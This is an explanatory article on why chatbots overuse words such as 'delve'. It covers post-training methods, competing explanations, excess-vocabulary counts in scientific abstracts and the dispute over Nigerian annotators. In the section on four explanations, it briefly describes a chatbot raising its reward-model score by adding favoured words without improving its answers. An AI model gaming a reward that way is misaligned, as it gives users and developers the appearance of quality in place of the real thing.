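# Why chatbots overuse words such as "delve": annotators, raters and reward models

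## How chatbots are trained, and four explanations for their overused words

Marker words are English words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that chatbots such as ChatGPT use far more often than people do when writing the same kind of text. They drew wide attention in 2024, after readers of scientific papers noticed a surge of "delve" in abstracts. They accompany a recognisable tone that is both formal and eager. Researchers and journalists have considered four possible causes: the English of the people AI companies pay to produce training data, the tastes of readers in general, the mathematics of training, and the texts the models imitate.

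An invented answer to the question of why farms need bees shows the manner:

> Bees play a pivotal role in modern agriculture, and their contribution is truly invaluable. To appreciate it, it is important to delve into the intricate relationship between pollinators and crops. Many fruits, nuts and vegetables depend on bees, which underscores the crucial need to protect their habitats. Supporting bees is not just an environmental choice; it is an investment in our shared future!

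The marker words are "pivotal", "invaluable", "delve", "intricate", "underscores" and "crucial". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) includes all six in a list of 32 compiled from earlier research. Each word is unremarkable by itself, but six of them in four sentences suggest that a chatbot wrote the passage. The passage also uses "it is" and never "it's", is enthusiastic about plain facts, and ends by replacing a modest claim with a grand one. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the media-literacy teacher Alex Mahadevan complains of such "broad, sweeping, emotional statements", and the linguist Karolina Rudnicka observes that ChatGPT avoids slang, colloquial language and contractions such as "gonna". A person in a hurry might have written, "Lots of crops won't set fruit without bees,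 so farmers should look after them."

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve", more often than people do. This is puzzling because developers train them on text that people wrote, so one would expect the word frequencies to be similar. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, call this mismatch "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation". The proposed explanations differ over which stage of training causes the overuse, so this section describes the stages first.

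### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which mainly continues text. When OpenAI's researchers asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories, presumably because lists of such requests are common on the web.

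Everyone whose writing ends up in the pretraining text slightly influences the model's vocabulary, and the developers influence it more because they choose the text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X, but Y" construction in chatbot prose, notes that a substantial fraction of web text is copywriting, motivational posts and landing pages, where such emphatic phrasing is associated with engagement. The web also now contains a great deal of chatbot text. Juzek and Ward note that today's language, including the overused words, will be training data for later models.

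Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest public account of its classic form. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who are paid to produce training data by writing example answers or judging the model's answers.

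The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, annotators wrote these answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Annotators' wording can enter the model most directly at this stage, because the model trains on their exact words, including any "delve" they write.

In more recent recipes, many of the example answers come from other models. Most developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI released all the data for its Tülu 3 recipe. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists about 939,000 prompts for SFT. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions for roughly 285,000 of them, which cover mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Another 9,500 come from No Robots, a collection by expert human annotators. A model trained on such a mixture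 can pick up another chatbot's habits even if no annotator shares them.

Preference tuning, which comes next, trains the chatbot on judgments of which answer is better. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. The first starts with raters comparing several answers to the same prompt. A rater is an annotator or a participant in an experiment who chooses the better of two or more texts. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of answers, or between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, higher for answers that raters would probably choose. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made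 high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT version.

The raters mostly ranked answers that the SFT model had produced, so they could make a marker word more or less common but could not introduce one that never appeared in those answers. The prompts used in reinforcement learning had no human labels, so the reward model alone scored the answers at that stage, whether or not it had learned the raters' preferences correctly.

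It is also unclear how much raters determine the outcome, because they follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guidelines, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility had caused this, because annotators may have rewarded hedged answers and the reward model then learned the pattern. They did not test this, but a preference for formal vocabulary could enter a model the same way, through the researchers' instructions rather than the raters' own taste.

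The newer form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the chatbot directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Juzek and Ward call both RLHF and DPO "learning from human feedback". The name fits less well than it used to, because many of these judgments now come from models.

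*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes the recipe for Tülu 3, in which several models answer each of about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. The scoring cost about $10,000, which is cheap for that many judgments. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* then proposes doing without the judge. A small model writes every preferred answer, a still smaller model writes the rejected one, and training relies on the difference in quality between the two models. Neither a person nor a machine compares the wording of the two answers. Commercial laboratories have not made public how far they have gone in the same direction.

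Tülu 3's training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks that have a checkable result, such as mathematics problems. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so a rater's liking for "intricate" has no obvious way to affect it.

### Writing answers, ranking answers and labelling toxic text

Annotation includes three different jobs, though public debate tends to treat "the annotators" as one workforce doing one job. Writing example answers supplies words to the model. Ranking answers only selects among words that a model has already produced. Labelling toxic text does neither, and it is the subject of the best-known reporting on annotation in Africa.

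That reporting comes from Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Beginning in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers, in three teams, read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Employees put the workload at 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put it at 70. OpenAI used the labels to build a toxic-text detector, a purpose it confirmed to TIME. The detector filtered ChatGPT's output and helped remove toxic passages from training data.

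A label of this kind records the category of a passage. It contains none of the worker's own vocabulary and doesn't record which of two polite answers the worker thinks reads better. At most, the labels affected which texts stayed in the training data, which is a very indirect way for "delve" to become more frequent. The Kenyan project is therefore poor evidence that Kenyan English shaped ChatGPT's style, even if it shows a lot about the working conditions.

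Ranking chatbot answers is easily confused with labelling toxic text. The Reuters Institute article explains how people rank answers, then discusses low pay and exposure to violent material. It contrasts the $15 an hour that Juzek and Ward paid the raters in their experiment with "less than $2" in the industry, which matches the wage that Perrigo reported for labelling toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. African annotators could still have worked on the later writing and ranking for ChatGPT. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing partners, and TIME could not establish whether it used others besides Sama.

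### Four explanations and what each predicts

Juzek and Ward list possible causes besides annotators, including the architecture of the models, algorithms such as the one that cuts text into tokens, the genre that a prompt asks for, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Some of these may well contribute. *Artificial Epanorthosis* argues that a chatbot's habits show more plainly than a writer's because the model puts out one token after another and cannot go back to revise. But Juzek and Ward point out that architecture doesn't explain why chatbots overuse these particular words, and the same is true of other causes this general. Four explanations address that question.

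| Explanation | Where the advantage comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | The annotators' own variety of English | The words are commoner in the annotators' English than in other varieties, and raters from elsewhere do not favour them |
| Rater preference | The judgment of people who compare answers | Raters from anywhere favour the words |
| Reward | The reward model, or the optimisation that follows | The score favours the words more than people do, or favours them where no person judged |
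| Imitation | Pretraining text or example answers, including answers by other models | The words are already frequent before preference tuning begins |

A Guardian article of April 2024 brought the dialect explanation to a wide public. A word that is ordinary in the business English of one country can sound stilted in another, and an annotator who grew up with it might write it, or prefer an answer containing it, without noticing. For the explanation to hold, the word must be more common in the annotators' dialect, and they must also favour it more than raters from elsewhere do. If "delve" were more common in Nigeria than in Britain but British raters favoured it just as much as Nigerian ones, the annotators' dialect would not explain the overuse, because a company with British raters would have ended up with the same chatbot.

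Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text in a hurry may take certain words as a sign of quality, which could explain why a rater would favour a word she would never use herself. On that view, the preference comes from the task, and moving the work to another country would change little. They leave other possibilities open, including age, because annotators tend to be young. If young raters across countries shared a preference that older raters lacked, neither the dialect explanation nor the rater-preference explanation would fit very well.

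Under the reward explanation, a chatbot can learn to overuse a word even if raters don't care about it. A reward model trains on a finite set of comparisons and can reward anything that tends to accompany the winning answer. If raters choose thorough answers, and thorough answers contain "crucial" more often than thin ones, the reward model may reward "crucial" itself. The chatbot can then raise its score by adding the word without being more thorough. In a milder version, raters have a very slight preference for the word and training enlarges it. Juzek and Ward similarly hypothesise that preferences too small to notice become entrenched when the process scales up. Separating the reward explanation from plain rater preference requires giving the same pairs of texts to people and to the reward model, and checking whether the model favours the words more strongly than people do.

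Imitation makes the simplest prediction, which is about timing, but timing is a less clean test than the table suggests. Annotators who write example answers pass on their dialect through imitation, so a marker word that appears after SFT fits both the dialect and imitation explanations until someone finds out who wrote the examples. Preference tuning can also bring in borrowed wording. Lambert and colleagues compared their own model's answers with those from other models, and where another model's answer won, DPO made that model's phrasing more probable. A word that becomes frequent only during preference tuning may therefore still have been copied.

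All four explanations can also be partly true of the same word. A model might learn to use "pivotal" at a modest rate from web copy, then use it more after training on example answers that another chatbot wrote. Raters might slightly prefer answers containing the word, and a reward model might exaggerate that preference. *Artificial Epanorthosis* proposes a mixed origin of this kind for the "not X, but Y" construction. It names two sources, web copywriting and annotators' rankings, and calls the second "probably the decisive one". The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares human text with the output of finished assistants and does not measure a base model, which would be needed to separate the two sources.

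## Counts of excess words in scientific papers

Testing any of the four explanations requires a list of words that chatbots overuse, and many such lists come from scientific abstracts. Researchers publish more than a million biomedical abstracts a year, all dated and in much the same style, and many researchers now write with a chatbot's help. If a word was rare in abstracts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became common soon afterwards, it is a good candidate for a marker word, unless something else explains its rise.

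### Expected and observed frequencies

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) developed a method that several later studies have reused. They based it on estimates of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and recorded which words each abstract contained. They measured a word's frequency as the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once, so an abstract that uses "crucial" five times counts the same as one that uses it once.

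A journal may start adding a copyright line or a "how to cite" note to its abstracts in a particular year, and the words in that text then appear to become suddenly more common. Kobak and colleagues wrote more than 100 search patterns to remove such text, which changed 286,744 abstracts.

To estimate how common a word would have been in 2024 without chatbots, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 by two more years. With *f* for the observed frequency, the formula is:

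expected(2024) = *f*(2022) + 2 × max(*f*(2022) − *f*(2021), 0)

Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. It gained 0.2 percentage points in a year, so the formula predicts 1.6% for 2024. If the word had been falling instead, the formula would predict its 2022 frequency rather than a further decline. This higher prediction makes the estimate of any excess more conservative. The calculation skips 2023 because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts.

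Kobak and colleagues then calculated the gap, which is the observed frequency minus the expected one, and the ratio, which is the observed frequency divided by the expected one. If 5% of abstracts in 2024 contained the invented word above, its gap would be 3.4 percentage points and its ratio about 3.1. The ratio highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" (13.8 times) and "showcasing" (10.7 times). The gap highlights common words that few readers would notice, such as "potential" (5.2 points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7).

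In this method, a word counts as excess if its gap is above one percentage point or its ratio is above a threshold that depends on how common the word is. Kobak and colleagues set the thresholds so that most words fell well short of them in the years before the Covid pandemic.

### The comparison with Covid

Scientific vocabulary changes every year, so a list of words that rose in 2024 means little without a comparison to earlier years. Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for each year from 2013. Some earlier ratios were also large, such as 40.4 for "zika" in 2017, well above the 28 for "delves". But no word had a gap of more than one percentage point between 2013 and 2019. Larger gaps appeared with the pandemic, and the number of excess words reached 190 in 2021 and 454 in 2024. Counting forms such as "delve" and "delves" as one word lowers these totals to 180 and 343.

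The excess words of 2024 also differed in kind from those of the pandemic. The researchers sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand, without seeing which year each came from. They separated content words, such as "masks" or "convolutional", which belong to a particular subject, from style words, such as "intricate" or "notably", which could appear in a paper about anything. Almost all the pandemic's excess words were content words, and content words were mostly nouns. Almost all those of 2024 were style words, 379 in total, and two-thirds of these were verbs. The pandemic explains the rise of "coronavirus", but it is hard to think of an event in 2023 that would explain the rise of "showcasing".

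### Why "at least 13.5%" is a lower bound

If 5.2 more abstracts in every hundred contain "potential" than expected, and only chatbots could have added the word to those extra abstracts, then chatbots must have processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Each abstract counts once, however often it uses the word, so a few abstracts that repeat it can't produce a large gap. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies the method to abstracts from Korean journals, warns that inferring chatbot use from an excess requires assumptions beyond the arithmetic. It also tests the method on abstracts from 2022. Almost none of these can have passed through ChatGPT, so any excess found in them measures how often the method gives a false positive.

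Counting a single word finds only the abstracts in which a chatbot happened to add it, so Kobak and colleagues combined words into sets. For each set, they took the share of abstracts containing at least one of its words and subtracted the expected share to get a gap. The gap was 13.6 points for a set of 291 rarer style words, each present in under 2% of abstracts, a cut-off they found by automatic search. It was 13.4 points for a set of ten common words they picked by hand to make the gap as large as possible: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". Averaging the two gaps gives the published estimate that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The four most common Covid words had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

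The true share is probably higher. A chatbot may edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words, or the author may delete them afterward. An abstract that would have contained "across" anyway adds nothing to the gap, even if a chatbot rewrote every sentence.

Figures from this research differ between versions. The team's February 2025 preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used 14.4 million abstracts through June 2024. It gave a lower bound of about 11% and listed 319 style words. The published version covers all of 2024, and growing chatbot use that year may explain much of the increase.

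### Checking the words against ChatGPT's own writing

Kobak and colleagues inferred which words chatbots favour from changes in published abstracts, without examining any chatbot output. Juzek and Ward also checked chatbot output directly. Like Kobak and colleagues, they used PubMed abstracts (26.7 million, containing 5.2 billion words and other tokens), but they counted every occurrence of a word and reported its frequency per million words.

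The two researchers began by comparing word frequencies in 2020 with those in 2024 up to early May, when their data ended. About 7,300 words had become more frequent by a statistically significant amount. Starting with the largest percentage increases, the researchers independently removed words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron" and "metaverse". They kept a word if they disagreed about it, and stopped when they had 50 words whose rise was unexplained.

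An unexplained rise in a word's use may have nothing to do with chatbots. "Mash" became ten times as common over the same period, and ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. So Juzek and Ward took 10,000 random abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each in a couple of sentences. They then gave it only the summary and asked for a new abstract of about 200 words, to imitate a researcher who gives a chatbot some notes and asks for an abstract. ChatGPT refused a few requests, which left 9,953 generated abstracts to compare with the originals.

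Of the 50 risers, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. They are "delve", "delves", "delved", "delving", "underscore", "underscores", "underscoring", "showcases", "showcasing", "surpasses", "surpassing", "intricate", "intricacies", "emphasizing", "advancements", "aligns", "boasts", "comprehending", "garnered", "groundbreaking" and "realm". The list counts each form of a word separately, so "delve" accounts for four of the 21 entries.

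| Word | Per million, abstracts from 2020 | Per million, abstracts from 2024 | Per million, ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 |
| emphasizing | 8.30 | 41.27 | 138.21 |
| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 18.12 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 319.37 |
| aligns | 1.55 | 5.68 | 6.71 |

"Delves" had the largest proportional rise, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, or about 68-fold. Abstracts in this collection average roughly 195 words, so the word went from appearing about once in 24,000 abstracts to once in 360. The multiple is large partly because the word was so rare before. "Underscores" rose only tenfold but gained about 41 occurrences per million words, compared with 14 for "delves".

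Researchers in 2024 used "underscore" twice as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did in the experiment, so text from that model, prompted in that way, can't account for the whole rise. Some researchers may have used different prompts or other models (GPT-4o-mini used the word far more often when Juzek and Ward tried it). The experiment shows that ChatGPT overuses these words in a realistic task, but its exact rates don't necessarily apply to chatbots in general.

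Juzek and Ward's list of 21 words is also deliberately short. Each word had to be among the 50 they kept, which favours words that were rare to begin with, because their frequency can multiply most easily. "Crucial" and "potential" had large gaps in the other study but are not on this list. A word's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that chatbots use it at a normal rate.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

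The surge has continued, and newer estimates of the share of chatbot-assisted papers are much higher than 13.5%. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used the 379 style words from the earlier study to analyse the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They tried to estimate the share itself, not just a lower bound.

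Let *h* be the share of papers that would contain a marker word if people wrote without chatbots, *m* the share among papers written with a chatbot's help, and *β* the proportion of papers written with such help. The observed share *f* is then a mixture:

*f* = (1 − *β*) × *h* + *β* × *m*

Rearranging gives *β* = (*f* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*). The trend from 2018 to 2022 supplies *h*, but *m* is unknown. It can be estimated by prompting chatbots, but Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier teams who did this for computer science abstracts from early 2024 reached 35% and 18%. Holzwarth's team instead used the fact that *m* cannot exceed 1, so *β* must be at least (*f* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%. The 17-point gap alone gives a lower bound of 17%, and dividing it by 0.67, the share of abstracts expected not to contain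 the word, raises the bound to 25%.

With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every chatbot-assisted paper should contain at least one, so *m* approaches 1 and the bound approaches the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues searched for the set that gave the highest bound without too much statistical error. On simulated data where the true share was known, the method came within two percentage points of it. On real papers, it gave 31% of abstracts for 2024, 53% for 2025 and 68% for December 2025. The December 2025 figure for full papers was 89%. This figure includes papers with any sign of chatbot editing and doesn't measure how much of each paper a chatbot wrote.

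These estimates depend heavily on the expected share. For one set of marker words, the share of full papers containing at least one rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. The resulting estimate of chatbot use was 68%, which implies an expected share of about 84%. If the share in people's own writing had instead risen to 88%, the same formula would give an estimate of about 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation becomes less reliable further from 2022, but note that their results broadly agree with surveys in which researchers report their own chatbot use.

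Other counts, using smaller collections or simpler measures, give similar results. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies the framework of Kobak and colleagues to that field and gets a figure of 26.9% of abstracts in 2025. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks 80 suspected marker words in journals from the open-access publisher MDPI. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of abstracts containing "enhance" rose from 3.1% to 11.6%, and the share containing "underscore" rose from 0.1% to 2.5%. Some words can be wrongly suspected of being chatbot favourites, however. "Thus" was also on the list, but its share fell from 4.8% to 2.6%.

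Measures that count each paper once miss repeated uses of a word within a paper. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) report that among biomedical papers that used "underscore", the average number of uses per paper rose from 1.22 in 2022 to 1.76 in 2025. New marker words keep appearing, while some older ones, including "delve", have declined. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in titles, and that neither word clearly exceeded its predicted frequency in real titles until 2025.

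### Differences between fields and countries

Computer science stands out in nearly every count. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. They tested 14,484 common words for a change of trend at 2022 and found 796 that surged, 71 that rose and then dropped, and 199 that declined, including "good", "happen" and "bigger". The changes were largest in computer science, smaller in health and life sciences and in physics, and smallest in mathematics, where notation leaves less room for prose. Kobak and colleagues likewise found a lower bound of about 20% for computational fields within biomedicine.

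Countries differ even more. For abstracts from 2024, Kobak and colleagues' bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computation papers from China. For full papers from 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest. Their estimates were 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom.

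These figures measure only visible chatbot use. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be quicker to notice that "delves" sounds unnatural and delete it, so native and non-native speakers could use chatbots equally often. *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together had a bound of 7%, against 25% for the MDPI journal *Sensors*, but this gap may partly reflect longer review, which delays the appearance of new habits in print. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true level of use is closer to the highest figures, because those may come from the authors who disguise it least.

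High figures for China or South Korea reflect chatbot use by authors there, so they don't show where the annotators who trained the chatbots live, which the dialect explanation depends on.

### Could this be ordinary language change?

Juzek and Ward report that almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. One could therefore object that chatbots have been blamed for an existing trend. English changes constantly, including in science, and scientists might have used "intricate" and "underscore" more often anyway.

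The earlier rise explains part of these increases. The 68-fold increase for "delves" is measured from 2020, so it includes any growth before ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues allow for growth between 2021 and 2022 when they calculate the expected frequency, which may be one reason their ratio for the same word is only 28. A ratio of 28 is still far too large for the earlier trend to explain, unless that trend suddenly steepened for some other reason. However, two years of data give only a weak estimate of a trend, so a longer record is a better test.

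Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed about 639,000 preprint abstracts in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, up to April 2026. Their monthly figures for the first three fields go back to 2015. They fitted a line to each feature of the writing and allowed it to jump and change slope in November 2022. The combined frequency of marker words rose more steeply after that date in all four collections, so the increase was not just the continuation of an earlier trend.

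Hubarava and Ineichen then moved the turning point to earlier dates. If the change were gradual, a false date should give about as large a change of slope as the real one. Earlier dates often picked up existing drift, which supports Juzek and Ward's observation, but November 2022 gave the largest change of slope in 19 of 20 comparisons. The method is poor at detecting words whose use surges and then falls, which is why "delve" showed no significant lasting change of slope. Hubarava and Ineichen decline to attribute the changes to chatbots, since machine translation, editorial practice and fashion could all have contributed.

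Gray's *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024), an early count, had already found the break in individual words by comparing suspected marker words with control words in a large database of papers. Between 2022 and 2023, "intricate" rose 117%, "commendable" 83% and "meticulous" 59%. Most of the words tested had shown no comparable jump in any earlier year. The objection has some force for particular words, such as "innovative" and "versatile", which had risen steadily for years and increased only slightly more in 2023.

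Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025), in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, examined whether words were displacing their synonyms, such as "crucial" displacing "essential", and found that whole groups of words with similar meanings tended to shift together. This fits a general change in style better than the competition between words that is often part of ordinary language change. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that plain, neutral expressions became less common while more formal and specialised ones became more common. It also compares the shifts in real papers with the changes a language model makes when it paraphrases a text. The changes found in both almost all involve general vocabulary rather than technical terms, as one would expect if chatbots were altering the phrasing while the subject matter changed with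 the science.

The geographic pattern is also hard to explain as a spontaneous fashion. In 2022, the marker words that Holzwarth and colleagues used for their country comparison were less common in papers from countries where English is mainly a second language. By 2025 the gap had nearly closed. A fashion among English speakers could have spread abroad, but hundreds of unrelated style words would have had to spread at once, within three years of ChatGPT's release.

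People may also have picked up the words from chatbots and now write them unaided, which is harder to rule out. In an interview with Science Friday, Juzek called it an open question whether words like "delve" have entered people's own language. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct editing, but their method cannot separate the two. If it is larger than they expect, the estimates of how many papers a chatbot has processed are too high, though chatbots would still be the source of the surge.

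### From published words to causes

Published papers are only indirect evidence of a chatbot's habits, because authors choose which of its words to keep. The experiment with generated abstracts is valuable because it counts words in text that no author has edited. Together, the two kinds of count are strong evidence that many scientists write with chatbots and that the chatbots favour a recognisable set of words.

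The counts are much weaker evidence of where the preference came from. Juzek and Ward used counts to test the simplest imitation explanation, that ChatGPT uses words as often as they appeared in its pretraining text. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in abstracts written by ChatGPT, but 3.2 times in abstracts of arXiv preprints, 0.8 times in a collection made up mostly of news and transcripts, and 0.5 times on Wikipedia. These collections are stand-ins, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. The differences make plain copying from pretraining text unlikely, but ChatGPT could still have learned the word from example answers during supervised fine-tuning.

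The timing of the surge also doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because it shows when scientists began using ChatGPT, not when in training the model began to overuse the word. The curve in PubMed would look the same whether the model learned "delves" from annotators' English, the preferences of raters from any country, a reward model's error or another model's answers.

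## Whether the words come from Nigerian or other annotators' English

The dialect explanation grew out of a dispute about one email. On 8 April 2024 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that a stranger had sent him a proposal that contained the word "delve". He took the word as a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that the post had more than 10 million views.

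Many of the people who objected were Nigerian, and TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected their replies. One user said "delve" was in normal use in Nigeria. Uju Anya compared Graham to American and British professors who punish African students for using English the professors assume they can't know. The writer Elnathan John said that schools had flogged many Nigerians for speaking their own languages, and that outsiders were now telling them nobody really used "delve". Another user suggested that people who grow up where English is not widely spoken use many "written-first" words because they learned the language from text.

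Graham then shifted to an argument about style, which has no bearing on whether "delve" identifies a chatbot. According to Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming 'delve' is only used by ChatGPT*, one user told him that Nigerians say "delve" especially when they address a formal gathering. Graham answered that this was exactly the problem, because formal language gets in the way in an email or an essay.

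The replies are good evidence that many Nigerians find the word ordinary, but the people replying did not claim that Nigerians had taught it to ChatGPT. That idea reached a wide public on 16 April through *TechScape*, a Guardian technology newsletter (Hern, 2024). Hern wrote that AI companies outsource the work of giving feedback on chatbot answers to English-speaking countries where labour is cheap, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in the English of England or the United States. He argued that the workers therefore supplied examples in their own English, and the chatbot ended up writing "slightly like an African". The software developer Simon Willison passed the idea on to his readers as "a pretty solid theory" (Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*).

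Hern gave figures for the rise of "delve" in medical papers but none for its frequency in Nigeria. His argument depends on three independent claims: that Nigerians wrote or ranked answers for ChatGPT, that Nigerian English uses the word more, and that annotators' own usage passes into a model strongly enough to matter.

### Who did the annotation

The only worker Hern names is Mophat Okinyi, a former ChatGPT content moderator in Nairobi who, with three others, petitioned the Kenyan government to investigate working conditions. His case is weak support for the argument because he worked in Kenya, not Nigeria. The Kenyan work that Perrigo documented was also labelling toxic text, which is very unlikely to have made chatbots overuse "delve".

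The people who wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. If their dialects shaped the model's vocabulary, the words it overuses most likely come from American English or the Englishes of Southeast Asia. However, OpenAI may have hired different people for ChatGPT.

Nigerians certainly did annotation work for the industry. Scale AI, which supplies training data to many chatbot developers, ran an annotation platform called Remotasks. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, gives a timeline of the platform's closure in several countries. Workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access on 7 March 2024, and the news site Rest of World reported the lockouts three weeks later. Nigerians on Remotasks had been without that work for a month when Graham posted his complaint.

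We can't tell from a worker's access to a platform which developer received the answers, or whether the job was ranking, writing or labelling. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI to train its Llama models, and points out that Meta later bought 49% of the company. But Reuters reported that deal in June 2025, almost two years after Llama 2 was released, so it is weak evidence of who annotated for that model. Chooi's study compares Llama models released before and after the lockout, which is a way to look for Nigerian influence without a list of annotators.

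The record makes it plausible that Nigerians worked on some chatbots, but it doesn't show that Nigerian annotators wrote or ranked ChatGPT's answers. It also gives no reason to single out Nigeria. Chooi lists Kenya and the Philippines too as countries with known annotator communities, and annotators from several countries would speak several dialects and wouldn't necessarily favor the same words.

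### "Delve" in Nigerian and American writing

Linguists compare varieties of English by counting words in corpora, collections of text sampled to represent a variety. Juzek and Ward checked how often their marker words occur in each variety in the International Corpus of English, a family of corpora that share a design. They found no evidence that the words were especially common in any variety, and concluded that this first analysis did not support the claim about Nigerian English.

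The corpora are small for this purpose. Most varieties have about a million words, and the marker words are rare. In the collection of news and transcripts that Juzek and Ward also counted, the frequencies of the 21 words ranged from 0.4 per million for "comprehending" to 14.1 for "boasts". "Delves" would appear about once in a million words. If Nigerians used it four times as often, it would appear about three times, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

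Together, the 21 words occur about 68 times per million words in the same news collection. A variety of English that used them three times as often would have around 200 occurrences per million, which would be hard to miss. Juzek and Ward's finding is therefore reasonable evidence against the idea that some national variety of English already sounded like ChatGPT in its vocabulary, but it is much weaker evidence about "delve" alone. The finding also averages over many kinds of writing and speech, whereas Hern's claim was about business English.

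Chooi did find a difference for "delve". He counted bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) containing "delve", "delves" or "delved". The written part of the Nigerian corpus had 5 among 400,782 bigrams. A sample of American writing from the Corpus of Contemporary American English had 22 among 7,004,385. That is about 12.5 per million in Nigerian writing and 3.1 in American writing, a fourfold difference in the direction Hern predicted.

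Five is a very small count to draw conclusions from, and it may overstate how many times anyone wrote the word, because one use can belong to two bigrams. The phrase "to delve into", for example, contains both "to delve" and "delve into". The Nigerian count could therefore come from as few as three uses. If a single author wrote "delve" twice, both times in the middle of a sentence, that author would have contributed four of the five bigrams. If the compilers of the corpus had instead chosen an author who never used the word, the Nigerian rate would have been 2.5 per million, below the American one.

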